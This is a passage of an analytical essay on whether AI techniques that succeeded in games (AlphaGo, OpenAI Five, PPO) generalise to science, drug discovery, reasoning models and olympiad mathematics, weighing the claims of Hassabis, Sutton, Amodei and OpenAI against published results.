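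Several, but not all, later DeepMind projects meet the conditions. Most of the projects in the table below appear in the Nobel lecture, and the last is from Hassabis's 2026 essay on AlphaGo.

| Project | What makes an answer better | Data or simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Faster matrix multiplication | Fewer multiplications, with a correct result | Exact arithmetic |
| Controlling plasma in a fusion reactor | Plasma closer to the chosen shape | Physics simulator |
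| Finding new materials | Greater calculated stability | Known crystals and physics calculations |
| Weather forecasting | Smaller difference from the weather that followed | Decades of records |
| Identifying harmful mutations | Closer agreement with medical classifications | Genetic and protein databases |
| AI co-scientist | No exact score | Scientific papers |

Matrix multiplication is the closest match to Go, since a program can check every candidate algorithm exactly. Weather forecasting has a clear score and plenty of data, but the system predicts what will happen instead of searching for the best option. The score for new materials is clear but incomplete, because a crystal predicted to be stable may be hard to make or have no use.

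The AI co-scientist is an exception to this rule, because its agents debate scientific hypotheses and no program can determine which one is best. Hassabis reports that it independently reached a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing and testing. The result is impressive, but people could tell the hypothesis was right only because the Imperial researchers had already done the experiments.

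### What AlphaFold took from AlphaGo

Hassabis writes in the 2026 essay that DeepMind has "applied its groundbreaking approach", meaning AlphaGo's, to many areas of science and mathematics. This is literally true of AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. The claim is much weaker for AlphaFold 2, which uses neural networks but not RL or tree search.

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for similar proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so the aligned sequences contain clues about which parts are close together. The network keeps one table for the sequences and another for every pair of positions in the protein. Its 48 blocks repeatedly update each table using the other. A second part of the network starts with all the amino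 acids at a single point, then moves and turns each one to build the structure. The program feeds its result back through the network three more times to refine it.

AlphaFold 2 learned this from protein structures that biologists had already worked out, whereas AlphaZero had to discover good moves by playing. For each training protein, a program compared the predicted positions of the atoms with the measured ones and adjusted the network to reduce the distances between them.

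One step of the training does resemble self-play. Jumper and colleagues used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and measured structures. But while the rules of Go determined who had won each practice game, only the network's own confidence scores separated good predictions from bad ones. The step improved accuracy considerably, but the network could reach high accuracy without it.

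The first AlphaFold was closer to the recipe in the Nobel lecture than AlphaFold 2 was. It predicted the distances between amino acids, turned them into a score for possible shapes, and adjusted a shape until the score stopped improving. This was a search guided by a learned model, though not a tree search like AlphaGo's. DeepMind's larger victory at CASP came from AlphaFold 2, which was less like AlphaGo because it replaced that search with a network that outputs the positions of the atoms directly.

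DeepMind removed more human knowledge from each new Go program, whereas Jumper and colleagues built knowledge of biology and geometry into AlphaFold 2. For example, if one amino acid is close to a second and the second is close to a third, then the first and third cannot be far apart, so the network considers amino acids three at a time when it updates its information about pairs. Its method for placing amino acids also works the same way however the protein is turned in space. Jumper and colleagues credit this built-in knowledge with helping the network learn from a limited number of structures.

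They did leave some things for the network to discover, such as how hydrogen bonds form. They also trained the whole system on the final structure instead of perfecting each intermediate step separately. Lupas and colleagues suspect that this helped by removing human bias, which sounds much like the lesson of AlphaZero. But the idea of training a structure predictor this way came from Mohammed AlQuraishi, a researcher outside DeepMind, who proposed it after the 2018 contest.

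AlphaFold 2 relied heavily on public science. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, describes it as built on decades of experimental work. Jumper and colleagues put the number of distinct proteins with measured structures at around 100,000. Even at six months each, measuring them would take 50,000 years of work. The network also depends on public collections of protein sequences, and its accuracy falls substantially when a search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large collections, including one they had assembled from mostly public data, the average GDT_TS on the CASP14 proteins fell by 6.1 points.

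AlphaGo influenced AlphaFold mainly through the choice of problem, the people involved and the confidence that deep learning could solve it. David Silver, for example, co-authored the AlphaFold 2 paper. AlphaGo's algorithm mostly did not carry over, so AlphaFold adds little to the case that AlphaZero's RL is a general method. AlphaFold does support Hassabis's rule for choosing problems. But because the rule selects problems that suit AI, success on them doesn't show that AI would do equally well on the problems it leaves out.

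AlphaFold is also not a general model. Hassabis calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized" and then argues that problems such as clean energy and poorly understood diseases need a system that can find connections between subjects and help propose new hypotheses.

General systems can now do some of AlphaFold's work. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI coding agents could predict protein structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well when they could use databases of sequences and structures, but much worse without them. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. AlphaFold 2 is much better at judging its own work. In tests by Jumper and colleagues, its confidence scores had a correlation of 0.76 with its accuracy.

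### What the 2020 score left out

After CASP14, Moult declared the structure problem largely solved for single protein chains. Lupas and colleagues agreed, but pointed out that biologists want to know much more. A protein moves, changes shape when it interacts with other molecules, and may fold only under certain conditions. AlphaFold 2's headline score compared one predicted shape with one measured shape, so it didn't measure any of this, or whether a drug would bind to the protein or help a patient.

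In 2022 CASP began to test some of these abilities by adding trial categories for RNA (a relative of DNA that also folds), for molecules with several shapes, and for proteins bound to small drug-like molecules. Predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, improved greatly that year as competitors adapted AlphaFold.

Progress was much slower in 2024, at CASP16. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, write that things "seem to have stalled". Most predictions for single proteins are already about as close to the measured structures as experimental error allows, but predictions for complexes have more room for improvement. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy.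 Among ten molecules with several distinct shapes, the assessors counted the predictions for five as partial successes, and competitors accurately predicted a previously unknown shape for only one.

RNA is a useful test of Hassabis's conditions. Like proteins, RNA has a huge number of possible shapes, and CASP can score predictions with the same GDT_TS. But the Protein Data Bank holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, and in 2024 it added only 116 entries containing RNA alone. At CASP16, deep learning predicted RNA structures no better than older methods did, and both did very poorly when no similar structure was available. RNA may also be inherently harder to predict, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the shortage of data is the more likely reason. If they are right, Hassabis was right to ask for data as well as a clear score.

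CASP16 also tested predictions for drug design. AlphaFold 3, a 2024 version that handles many kinds of molecule, placed small molecules in proteins with a median error just over 1 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider about half of its results accurate enough for chemists to use, but warn that these were relatively easy cases. Predictions of how strongly the molecules bind were poor. Their rank correlation with experiment was 0.42. If there are no ties, that means they put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions did not improve when the organisers then gave competitors the true structures, so the errors were evidently not due to inaccurate structures.

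For 2026, CASP sought out areas where deep learning still struggles. It told laboratories that a protein AlphaFold 3 can model well is "likely not a CASP-grade challenge". Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin placed first in several categories. The team combined several prediction systems and chose among their answers. The rankings compare teams on these harder problems but don't measure how accurate the predictions were, so they don't establish whether the plateau has ended.

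### From protein structures to medicines

Hassabis hopes to repeat AlphaFold's success in drug development. In a 2025 talk at the University of Cambridge, he said that developing a drug takes ten years on average and asked whether AI could cut that to months, or perhaps one day weeks. Isomorphic Labs (2026), the company he founded for this purpose, announced $5 billion in new funding in November. It reported positive results from preclinical work, which comes before tests in people, and said its first drug programmes were still heading towards clinical trials.

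Isomorphic Labs' prediction tools have clearly improved. In February, the company reported that its drug-design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how small molecules fit into proteins. Better predictions should help chemists choose which molecules to make, but a molecule can bind as intended and still be toxic, or act on a protein that turns out not to matter for the disease.

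Clinical trials can answer those questions, but slowly. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives typical success rates of about 70% for the first phase of trials, 33% for the second and 25–30% for the third. At those rates, only 6–7% of drugs that enter trials get through all three. The third phase alone takes one to four years. Drug development has a clear objective but lacks the fast, accurate simulator that Go had, and its data arrive one trial at a time. AI may shorten the search for a promising molecule to months, but to do the same for the whole process, it would have to predict trial results well enough to replace much of the testing in people.

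As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed with AI. The agency is due to decide on the closest candidate, zasocitinib, in early 2027, but people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug, because its discoverer, Nimbus, used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning.

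## The view from scale: skills generalise once training is large and broad enough

Hassabis uses games as a guide to which scientific problems suit AI, while OpenAI drew a lesson about computing power from the video game Dota 2. Its researchers chose the game because they expected it to force them to invent new algorithms, but they found that an existing algorithm could beat the world champions if they ran it on enough machines for long enough. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, still holds a broader version of this belief. He thinks a model that trains at a large enough scale, on varied enough tasks, also becomes good at tasks outside its training. The Dota project produced strong evidence that scale works in one game, but much less evidence about whether skills transfer to other tasks.

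### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one of more than a hundred characters, called heroes. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, took about 20,000 actions in that time, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. It could see only the parts of the map near its own team's units and buildings.

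Many researchers doubted that existing RL could handle this. After OpenAI won a simpler one-on-one version of the game in August 2017, Irpan (2017) wrote in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot And I Have Opinions* that the full game would still require "new ideas". OpenAI (2019) recalls that its own team expected to need something like hierarchical RL, in which one part of a system sets subgoals for another.

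The team used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that OpenAI had published in 2017. PPO estimates how much better an action turned out than the program had expected. This difference is called the advantage, A. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, but it limits how much the program gains from any single change. It maximises the average of this quantity:

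**min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )**

Here r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose the program chose an action with probability 10%, the action worked well, and ε is 0.2. Raising the probability to 12% increases the quantity, but raising it further does not increase it any more. The program has to play more games before it can raise the probability again, so a few lucky results cannot change its play too much.

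OpenAI Five's designers gave it more guidance than AlphaZero had. They rewarded it for winning and also for things that human players track, such as gold and kills. For the one-against-one game, OpenAI (2018) also trained a version whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost. This version learned about ten times more slowly and reached the level of a semi-professional, well below OpenAI's best program. Rewards for the result alone could therefore produce good play, but using the designers' knowledge of Dota greatly reduced the computing needed.

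OpenAI also had to make the program give more weight to distant rewards. At first, a reward 46 seconds away counted half as much as an immediate one, and OpenAI gradually lengthened this half-life to five minutes. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO was half a second. The algorithm still worked with the longer half-lives, which is why OpenAI concluded that researchers had not been "giving today's algorithms enough credit".

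The table shows how computing power grew. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day. The early estimates come from OpenAI (2018), and the last from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019).

| Version | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 8 | Beats a leading professional, one against one |
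| June 2018 | 11 | Beats amateur teams |
| Early August 2018 | 35 | Beats a team of very strong players 2–1 |
| April 2019 | 770 | Beats OG, the world champions, 2–0 |

OpenAI's Dota 2 program lost only one game in early August, after the audience deliberately picked a bad set of heroes for it. Before that game began, the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%. Later that month it lost both its games against professionals at The International, Dota 2's main tournament. According to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International*, the human teams sometimes created situations that the bots could not escape. OpenAI attributes the program's improvement between these losses and its win over OG mainly to eight times as much training compute. By the time it beat OG, the program had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself.

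A few days after the win, OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five to look for weaknesses. Berner and colleagues report that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting as wins the 3,140 that human teams abandoned. It won 99.0% of the games that people finished. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

All these games were narrower than ordinary Dota. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the 117 heroes and could not use items that let a player control several units. Fixed scripts bought its items, and it received positions and health as numbers instead of reading them from the screen. Going from 5 heroes to 18 had barely slowed training, so the team tried 25. After several weeks, OpenAI Five played the new heroes at about the 95th percentile of human players, which was too weak for a match against professionals, so the team went back to a smaller set. The team had no time to test whether a larger network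 or longer training would have solved the problem.

Scale also explains less of the win than the table suggests. After the match, Berner and colleagues trained a new program from scratch with the final code and settings. It used 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth as much as the original, and won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG. Much of the original computing had therefore gone into finding out how to set up the training, and what the team learned about the game and the training system cut the computing needed by at least a factor of five. Large scale was still necessary, since 150 petaflop/s-days was an enormous amount for the time.

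Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on the project, recalled in a 2025 interview with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that performance doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of processor cores. But Berner and colleagues found that processing eight times as much data in each update made early training only about 2.5 times as fast. They also found that using data just a few minutes out of date slowed learning considerably.

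### The robot hand

OpenAI hoped from the start that the project would lead beyond games. GeekWire reported that, after the 2017 win, Brockman called it a step towards systems that could learn messy real-world tasks, "like being a surgeon". In the first real-world test, a five-fingered robot hand had to turn a block until a chosen face pointed the right way.

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained the hand's controller with the version of PPO used to train OpenAI Five, "without any modifications". They trained it entirely in a simulator, which could measure the block's position exactly. At each step the controller received a reward equal to the reduction in the angle between the block and its target, with 5 added for reaching the target and 20 subtracted for dropping the block.

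Because the simulator was only a rough copy of the real hand, the researchers randomly varied the friction, the weight of the block, the strength of the motors and many other properties between practice attempts. According to OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018), a controller trained this way typically completed 13 successful rotations in a row on the real hand when motion sensors tracked the block, and 11.5 when cameras tracked it. A controller trained without the random variation typically completed none.

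The same training code worked for a team strategy game and a robot hand, which is good evidence that PPO is a general method. It doesn't show that the model was general or that skills transferred from Dota, because the hand had its own network, settings and training run, and used nothing that OpenAI Five had learned. Even a different object, an eight-sided prism, required a new controller. MIT Technology Review's *An AI-driven robot hand spent a hundred years teaching itself to rotate* (2018) judged the hand far too clumsy for a factory or a warehouse.

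The random variation does provide some evidence about breadth. OpenAI's researchers had seen the same effect in Dota, where an early agent beat other bots but was confused by people until the researchers randomised its units' health and speed in training. In both projects, the system learned to handle whatever had varied in training but often failed on anything else. The hand failed with a sphere after a few rotations, perhaps because the researchers had not varied anything that affects rolling. Brockman recalls that at the 2017 tournament the bot lost a game to a professional who used an item it had never trained against, and the team stayed up until 4 a.m. to add it to the training.

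One exception was OpenAI Five, which could play on a team with people even though it had trained only alongside copies of itself. Its designers were "very surprised" that this worked. The skill extended beyond the training conditions, although the rules and aim of the game stayed the same.

Berner and colleagues generalised cautiously from the result. They suggested that their methods could solve any continuous contest between two opposing teams if computers can run hundreds of thousands of simulations of it at once, a description that fits many games but almost no jobs.

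OpenAI's plans went much further. In 2018 it described its main route to AGI as a cycle of developing a learning algorithm, scaling it up on hard simulated tasks and applying the result to the real world. OpenAI (2024) says its research progress in early 2017 had already convinced it that AGI would take billions of dollars of computing. That was before its first public Dota win, so the win cannot have been the only reason for this belief. But Dota did affect where the computing came from. PC Gamer quotes a court document saying that Elon Musk, another co-founder, phoned Microsoft's chief executive in 2017 to ask for more discounted computing for the Dota project.

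OpenAI soon stopped repeating the cycle in its original form. It closed its robotics team in 2021 and concentrated on areas where data was easier to get, above all language. But it remained willing to spend heavily on a simple method that kept improving.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and the Big Blob of Compute

A month before the match against OG, Richard Sutton published a general argument for that readiness. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton writes that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then stalls. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and a method that can use more of it, through search or learning, overtakes the hand-built one.

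Sutton gives four examples. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game, and in Go, search and self-play did the same about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for hand-chosen features such as edges.

All four fields have clear scores. Chess and Go have winners. A program can count the errors in a speech recogniser's transcript by comparing it with one that a person wrote, and it can compare an image label with the label that people chose. These scores let researchers see that one method had overtaken another and gave the learning systems something to improve against. The essay has no example from work such as teaching or giving policy advice. It may still be right about such work, but its evidence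 comes from fields where more computing could readily produce a better score.

AlphaFold 2 is an awkward case for Sutton, since it won the CASP competition in 2020 with a good deal of geometry and biology built in. Sutton does argue that built-in knowledge helps in the short run, and AlphaFold 3 fits that argument because it dropped some of the geometry. But he sets no time limit, so any success of a hand-built design could be explained the same way.

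Amodei had reached a similar view at OpenAI and wrote it up in "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described the document in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He dates it to 2017 but also says that GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, had just come out at the time. GPT-1 came out in June 2018, so the 2017 date may be misremembered.

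The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter little and seven other things matter a lot. The table matches these seven with features of OpenAI Five, one of the projects Amodei mentions as background to the document.

| Factor | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|
| Raw computing power | 770 petaflop/s-days |
| Quantity of data | About 45,000 years of play |
| Quality and breadth of data | 17 heroes, with random variation in training |
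| Length of training | 180 days, spread over ten months |
| An objective that still works at enormous scale | Winning and gaining resources against an equally strong opponent |
| Normalisation and conditioning (two factors) | Limits on the size of each update |

Normalisation and conditioning keep the numbers inside a network in a workable range, so a large training run does not break down. Amodei's objective can be predicting text, as in pretraining, or reaching a goal, as in RL. For RL, he includes exact rewards, as in mathematics and code, and more subjective ones based on human preferences.

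This hypothesis differs from a plain belief in bigger computers because it also requires broad training data, and that requirement is the hardest part to test. If a model fails at a new kind of task, a defender can always reply that its training was not broad enough. The hypothesis yields a definite prediction only when someone says in advance how much variety should be enough and for which tasks.

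### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

For several years after 2019, the best evidence for the hypothesis came from pretraining. RL was used less in language models, mostly to make them more helpful to users. That changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models that have learned, mostly through RL, to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

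The idea came partly from poker. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, had earlier built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) recalls that research groups competed by making their poker models bigger, and that one such program lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands in 2015. He said in a 2024 TED talk that letting a program think for about 20 seconds per hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger. Language models seemed to offer the same opportunity. Training them had become very expensive, but an answer from ChatGPT cost less than a cent, so there was plenty of room to spend more on each answer.

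OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, included two charts of o1's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. One plotted accuracy against the computing used in RL, and the other against the computing used to think about each problem. Accuracy rose fairly steadily in both, but the horizontal axes were logarithmic. The pattern is roughly:

**accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(compute)**

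If b is 20 percentage points, a tenfold increase in compute takes a model from 40% to 60%, and reaching 80% takes another tenfold increase, or a hundred times the original amount. The charts had no figures for compute on their axes, so outsiders could see the shape of the trend but could not work out how much compute it required. The line must also bend eventually, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues at Meta and several universities used over 400,000 processor-hours to study how RL scales, and found that S-shaped curves, which level off, fitted the results well.

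OpenAI did not explain exactly what it had rewarded. Four months later, DeepSeek reported that it had rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and for following a fixed layout. DeepSeek's charts, which plot training steps instead of computing power, show accuracy on the same exam rising as the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens, or word fragments, to thousands. DeepSeek had not rewarded length, but the model wrote more because longer reasoning, in which it sometimes went back and checked its work, more often led to a correct answer.

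R1-Zero is closer to OpenAI Five than to AlphaZero. DeepSeek tried AlphaZero's kind of tree search but could not make it work well at scale, partly because a model can continue a text in far more ways than a player can continue a game. It also gave up on rewarding individual steps of reasoning. It succeeded with a relative of PPO and a simple reward at the end, which is the sort of outcome Sutton would expect. The important difference from OpenAI Five is that R1-Zero began as a pretrained model rather than with random play.

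Both companies also reported where the gains were smaller. In OpenAI's blind comparisons, people preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not in some writing tasks. DeepSeek said that R1 had improved little in software engineering, even though tests can check the work, because the tests took so long to run that the company had done little RL there.

### Amodei and Patel on breadth

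Amodei told Patel that Anthropic sees the same steady gains from RL across "a wide variety of RL tasks" that published results show in mathematics. Anthropic has not published its own curves, so the only evidence is the account of Amodei, who has good access to the data but also an interest in promoting his company.

Patel raised an objection, which he loosely attributed to Sutton, that a system with the core of human learning would not need specially built practice tasks to learn to use Excel or a web browser. Labs now train models on many RL environments, each of which combines a task, the setting in which the model attempts it, and a scoring rule. Patel asked why labs would pay companies to teach a model to use Slack if a model that learns on the job is close.

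Amodei answered with the history of pretraining. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of books and did not do well on other kinds of text. GPT-2, in 2019, was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it began to do things nobody had trained it to do. Amodei recalls giving it a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression. He thinks RL is at an earlier point on the same path. It started with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. On this view, an environment built around Slack adds variety to the training, and Anthropic does not need one for every program an office uses.

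The precedent is real, but it doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. GPT-2 also had about 13 times as many parameters as GPT-1 and learned from much more text, so size may account for part of the change. Patel's evidence is ambiguous too. A company that expected broad transfer would still build environments for popular office software, since it could immediately sell a model that used such software well. Controlled transfer experiments are a better way to decide between the two accounts.

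Labs do not publish what they spend on RL environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. They may not have spent that much, but the discussion suggests how highly they valued variety. A market has grown up to supply these environments. Labelbox, a sponsor of Patel's interview with Amodei, advertised RL tasks and environments made with the help of subject experts.

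The computing needed to train on these environments is a separate cost. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now doubts that more scaling alone would transform AI, has said that companies use more computing for RL than for pretraining. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* notes that he based this on "what people say on Twitter".

Amodei puts the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. About half of the remaining 10% covers upheavals, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories. The other half reflects his doubt about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He has no such doubt about programming, and expects models to do the whole job within one or two years, barring an upheaval.

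Patel thought this division implied doubt about whether models had learned to generalise. People become good both at work that produces a clear result and at work that doesn't, so anyone who believed models could generalise should not need to treat the two so differently. Amodei replied that he was almost certain because "we already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". In the scenario he considers unlikely, models master everything verifiable and many of their skills carry over to other work, but some of that work stays out of reach. Patel doubted that even software engineering would be fully automated in that case, since an engineer may also have to write long memos about a project's direction.

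The comparison with GPT-2 is weakest here because RL needs a separate way of scoring each kind of task. The web already contained novels, expedition plans and scientific arguments, and predicting the next word gave a score for all of them. Labs can build a very broad collection of RL environments and still have few good examples of the work that is hardest to score. GPT-2 got better at the many kinds of writing it was trained on, but Amodei expects RL to do the harder job of improving work that exact rewards largely leave out, with subjective rewards making up some of the difference.

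## Competition mathematics and the claim of general-purpose reasoning

A written proof falls between the two kinds of work that Amodei and Patel discussed. No program can grade a proof written in ordinary prose with certainty, but experts usually agree on whether it is valid. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that one of its language models had written such proofs well enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), using general techniques. Fifteen months later, the company published hundreds of research results by a newer model. If the techniques work wherever answers are hard to check, they should remove much of Amodei's remaining doubt.

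### The IMO Grand Challenge

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics competition for school students and has taken place almost every year since 1959. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems in algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), geometry and number theory. Each problem requires a full proof and is worth seven points, for a maximum score of 42.

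In 2019, a group of researchers proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, to build an AI that could win gold. To avoid arguments about marking, they proposed that the AI receive each problem and return its proof in Lean. Lean's core checker would have to accept the proof within ten minutes, roughly the time they thought a human judge needs to mark a student's solution. The AI would have the same hours as a contestant but unlimited computing power. It could not use the internet or earn partial credit, and its makers would have to open-source it before the competition.

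These rules would have made the olympiad resemble Go, with a program deciding whether the AI had won. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who sat on the committee, also wanted the rules to promote proof-checking software and open methods. In a forum discussion that Thaman (2025) started with *gdm claims gold medal*, Buzzard said the challenge was meant "absolutely to demand" both.

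### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

DeepMind's 2024 entry followed the formal part of this plan. Its main system, AlphaProof, combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's RL algorithm. People have written far fewer proofs in Lean than in ordinary language, so the laboratory first needed more training material. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), researchers trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched through possible proof steps to prove or disprove each statement. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, the training program used it to improve the language model, which could then solve harder problems. The system worked through millions of problems in the weeks before the competition.

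A bad translation does little harm in this kind of training. Even if Gemini garbles a problem, the result is usually a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean can check the attempt. In the competition, where a garbled translation would have meant solving the wrong problem, people translated the six problems by hand.

AlphaProof also kept learning during the competition. It generated variations of the problem it was working on, proved some of them and trained on those proofs until it found a full solution. This requires a verifier that can check proofs of new problems without an answer key.

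A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry. It pairs a language model, which suggests extra points and lines to draw, with a symbolic engine that uses fixed rules to work out what follows from them. One of the 2024 problems was to prove that two angles in a diagram add up to 180°. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point that formed a right angle with two of the existing points. This created several pairs of similar triangles, which the engine could use to complete the proof. The system solved this problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. It also solved 83% of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for the first AlphaGeometry.

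Together the two systems solved four of the six problems and earned 28 points, one short of a gold medal. They solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist and one of the two mathematicians who marked the solutions, found one of the constructions well beyond what he had thought possible at the time.

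The systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others. Wieser (2024) shared the news on a forum for Lean users in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*. Buzzard jokingly asked there whether three days on a problem could count towards a silver medal, since the students would also have solved far more with that much time, but still congratulated the team on a large advance. AlphaZero's RL had now succeeded outside board games, though still in a domain where a computer scored every attempt exactly.

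### Two gold medals without Lean

In 2025, DeepMind and OpenAI entered models that read the problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language. Each solved the first five problems and scored 35 points.

DeepMind attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems using a version of Gemini with a mode called Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning at once and combines them. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that DeepMind trained the model with new RL techniques on data that included theorem proving, and gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general tips on approaching IMO questions. IMO coordinators marked the answers by the same criteria as the students' work. The coordinators confirmed that the solutions were correct but did not examine the model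 or how DeepMind had run it.

OpenAI arranged the marking of its model's proofs itself. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) collects posts in which OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and finalized the score once they all agreed. The model had the same amount of time as a contestant and no tools or internet access. It gave no answer to the sixth problem, a hard one in combinatorics.

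The table compares these entries with DeepMind's 2024 systems and with Seed Prover, a specialised Lean system. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, announced Seed Prover's result the same week (ByteDance Seed, 2025).

| Entry | Language of the proofs | Time | Points | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Formal | Up to three days for a problem | 28 | Two mathematicians, by IMO rules |
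| Gemini Deep Think (2025) | Ordinary | Within the 4.5-hour limit | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| OpenAI's experimental model (2025) | Ordinary | Two 4.5-hour sessions | 35 | Three former medallists hired by OpenAI |
| Seed Prover (2025) | Formal | Three days | 30 | IMO |

Seed Prover found complete proofs for all five of those problems after more searching. *Aristotle* (2025), from the company Harmonic, describes another system that reached gold level on the same problems by combining Lean, informal reasoning and a dedicated geometry solver. Specialised systems could therefore do about as well as the general language models. A score of 35 measures how well a system solves olympiad problems, but not whether its methods would work elsewhere.

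Neither gold medal met the terms of the Grand Challenge, because the models were proprietary and did not use Lean. Thaman said that the assumption behind the challenge, that a winning AI would need a formal proof system, had turned out to be weak.

### OpenAI's claim to generality

Wei wrote that the model had reached this level "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling". Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on an answer. Noam Brown, who also worked on the project, said that the model was not specific to the IMO, unlike earlier systems built only for Go, Dota or poker, and that the team had developed techniques that made language models much better at "hard-to-verify tasks". Brown contrasted olympiad proofs, which run to several pages and take experts hours to grade, with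 the exam used to test o1, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

The core team of Wei, Brown and Sheryl Hsu gave further details in an interview for Sequoia Capital, *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Their final push lasted about two months, although they relied on the work of many colleagues. They let the model think for longer and used several agents to pursue many lines of work in parallel. Hsu said that nothing at the core of the system was built specially for the IMO and that it used the same infrastructure as the company's other models. Brown said OpenAI had used the techniques, or planned to use them, in other systems, but he would not describe them in detail.

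Wei's team had turned down Lean because they wanted methods with wider use. Wei argued that people can reason informally about much more of the world than they can formalise. This is a good reason, and the choice made their approach truly different from AlphaProof, which could not start on a problem until someone had put it into formal language.

Wei's statement is about a general method, while Brown's remark that the model was not specific to the IMO is about a general model. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, asked whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else. Wei answered that the team had focused on general RL techniques and was excited to use them in other domains. Brown said that building these techniques into OpenAI's other models would take time. Neither reported that practice in mathematics had improved the model at anything else.

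### Whether a proof is hard to verify

A proof is harder to mark than a whole-number answer but much easier to judge than a business plan. OpenAI's three graders reached agreement on every proof, while the experts who compared professional work for *GDPval* agreed much less often. OpenAI's graders may have conferred, so the two cases are not strictly comparable, but the gap is consistent with how disagreements are settled in each kind of work. Mathematicians can settle a disagreement about a proof by finding the step that fails. Two investors who disagree about a business plan may have to wait years for the result, and even then the company may have failed through bad luck.

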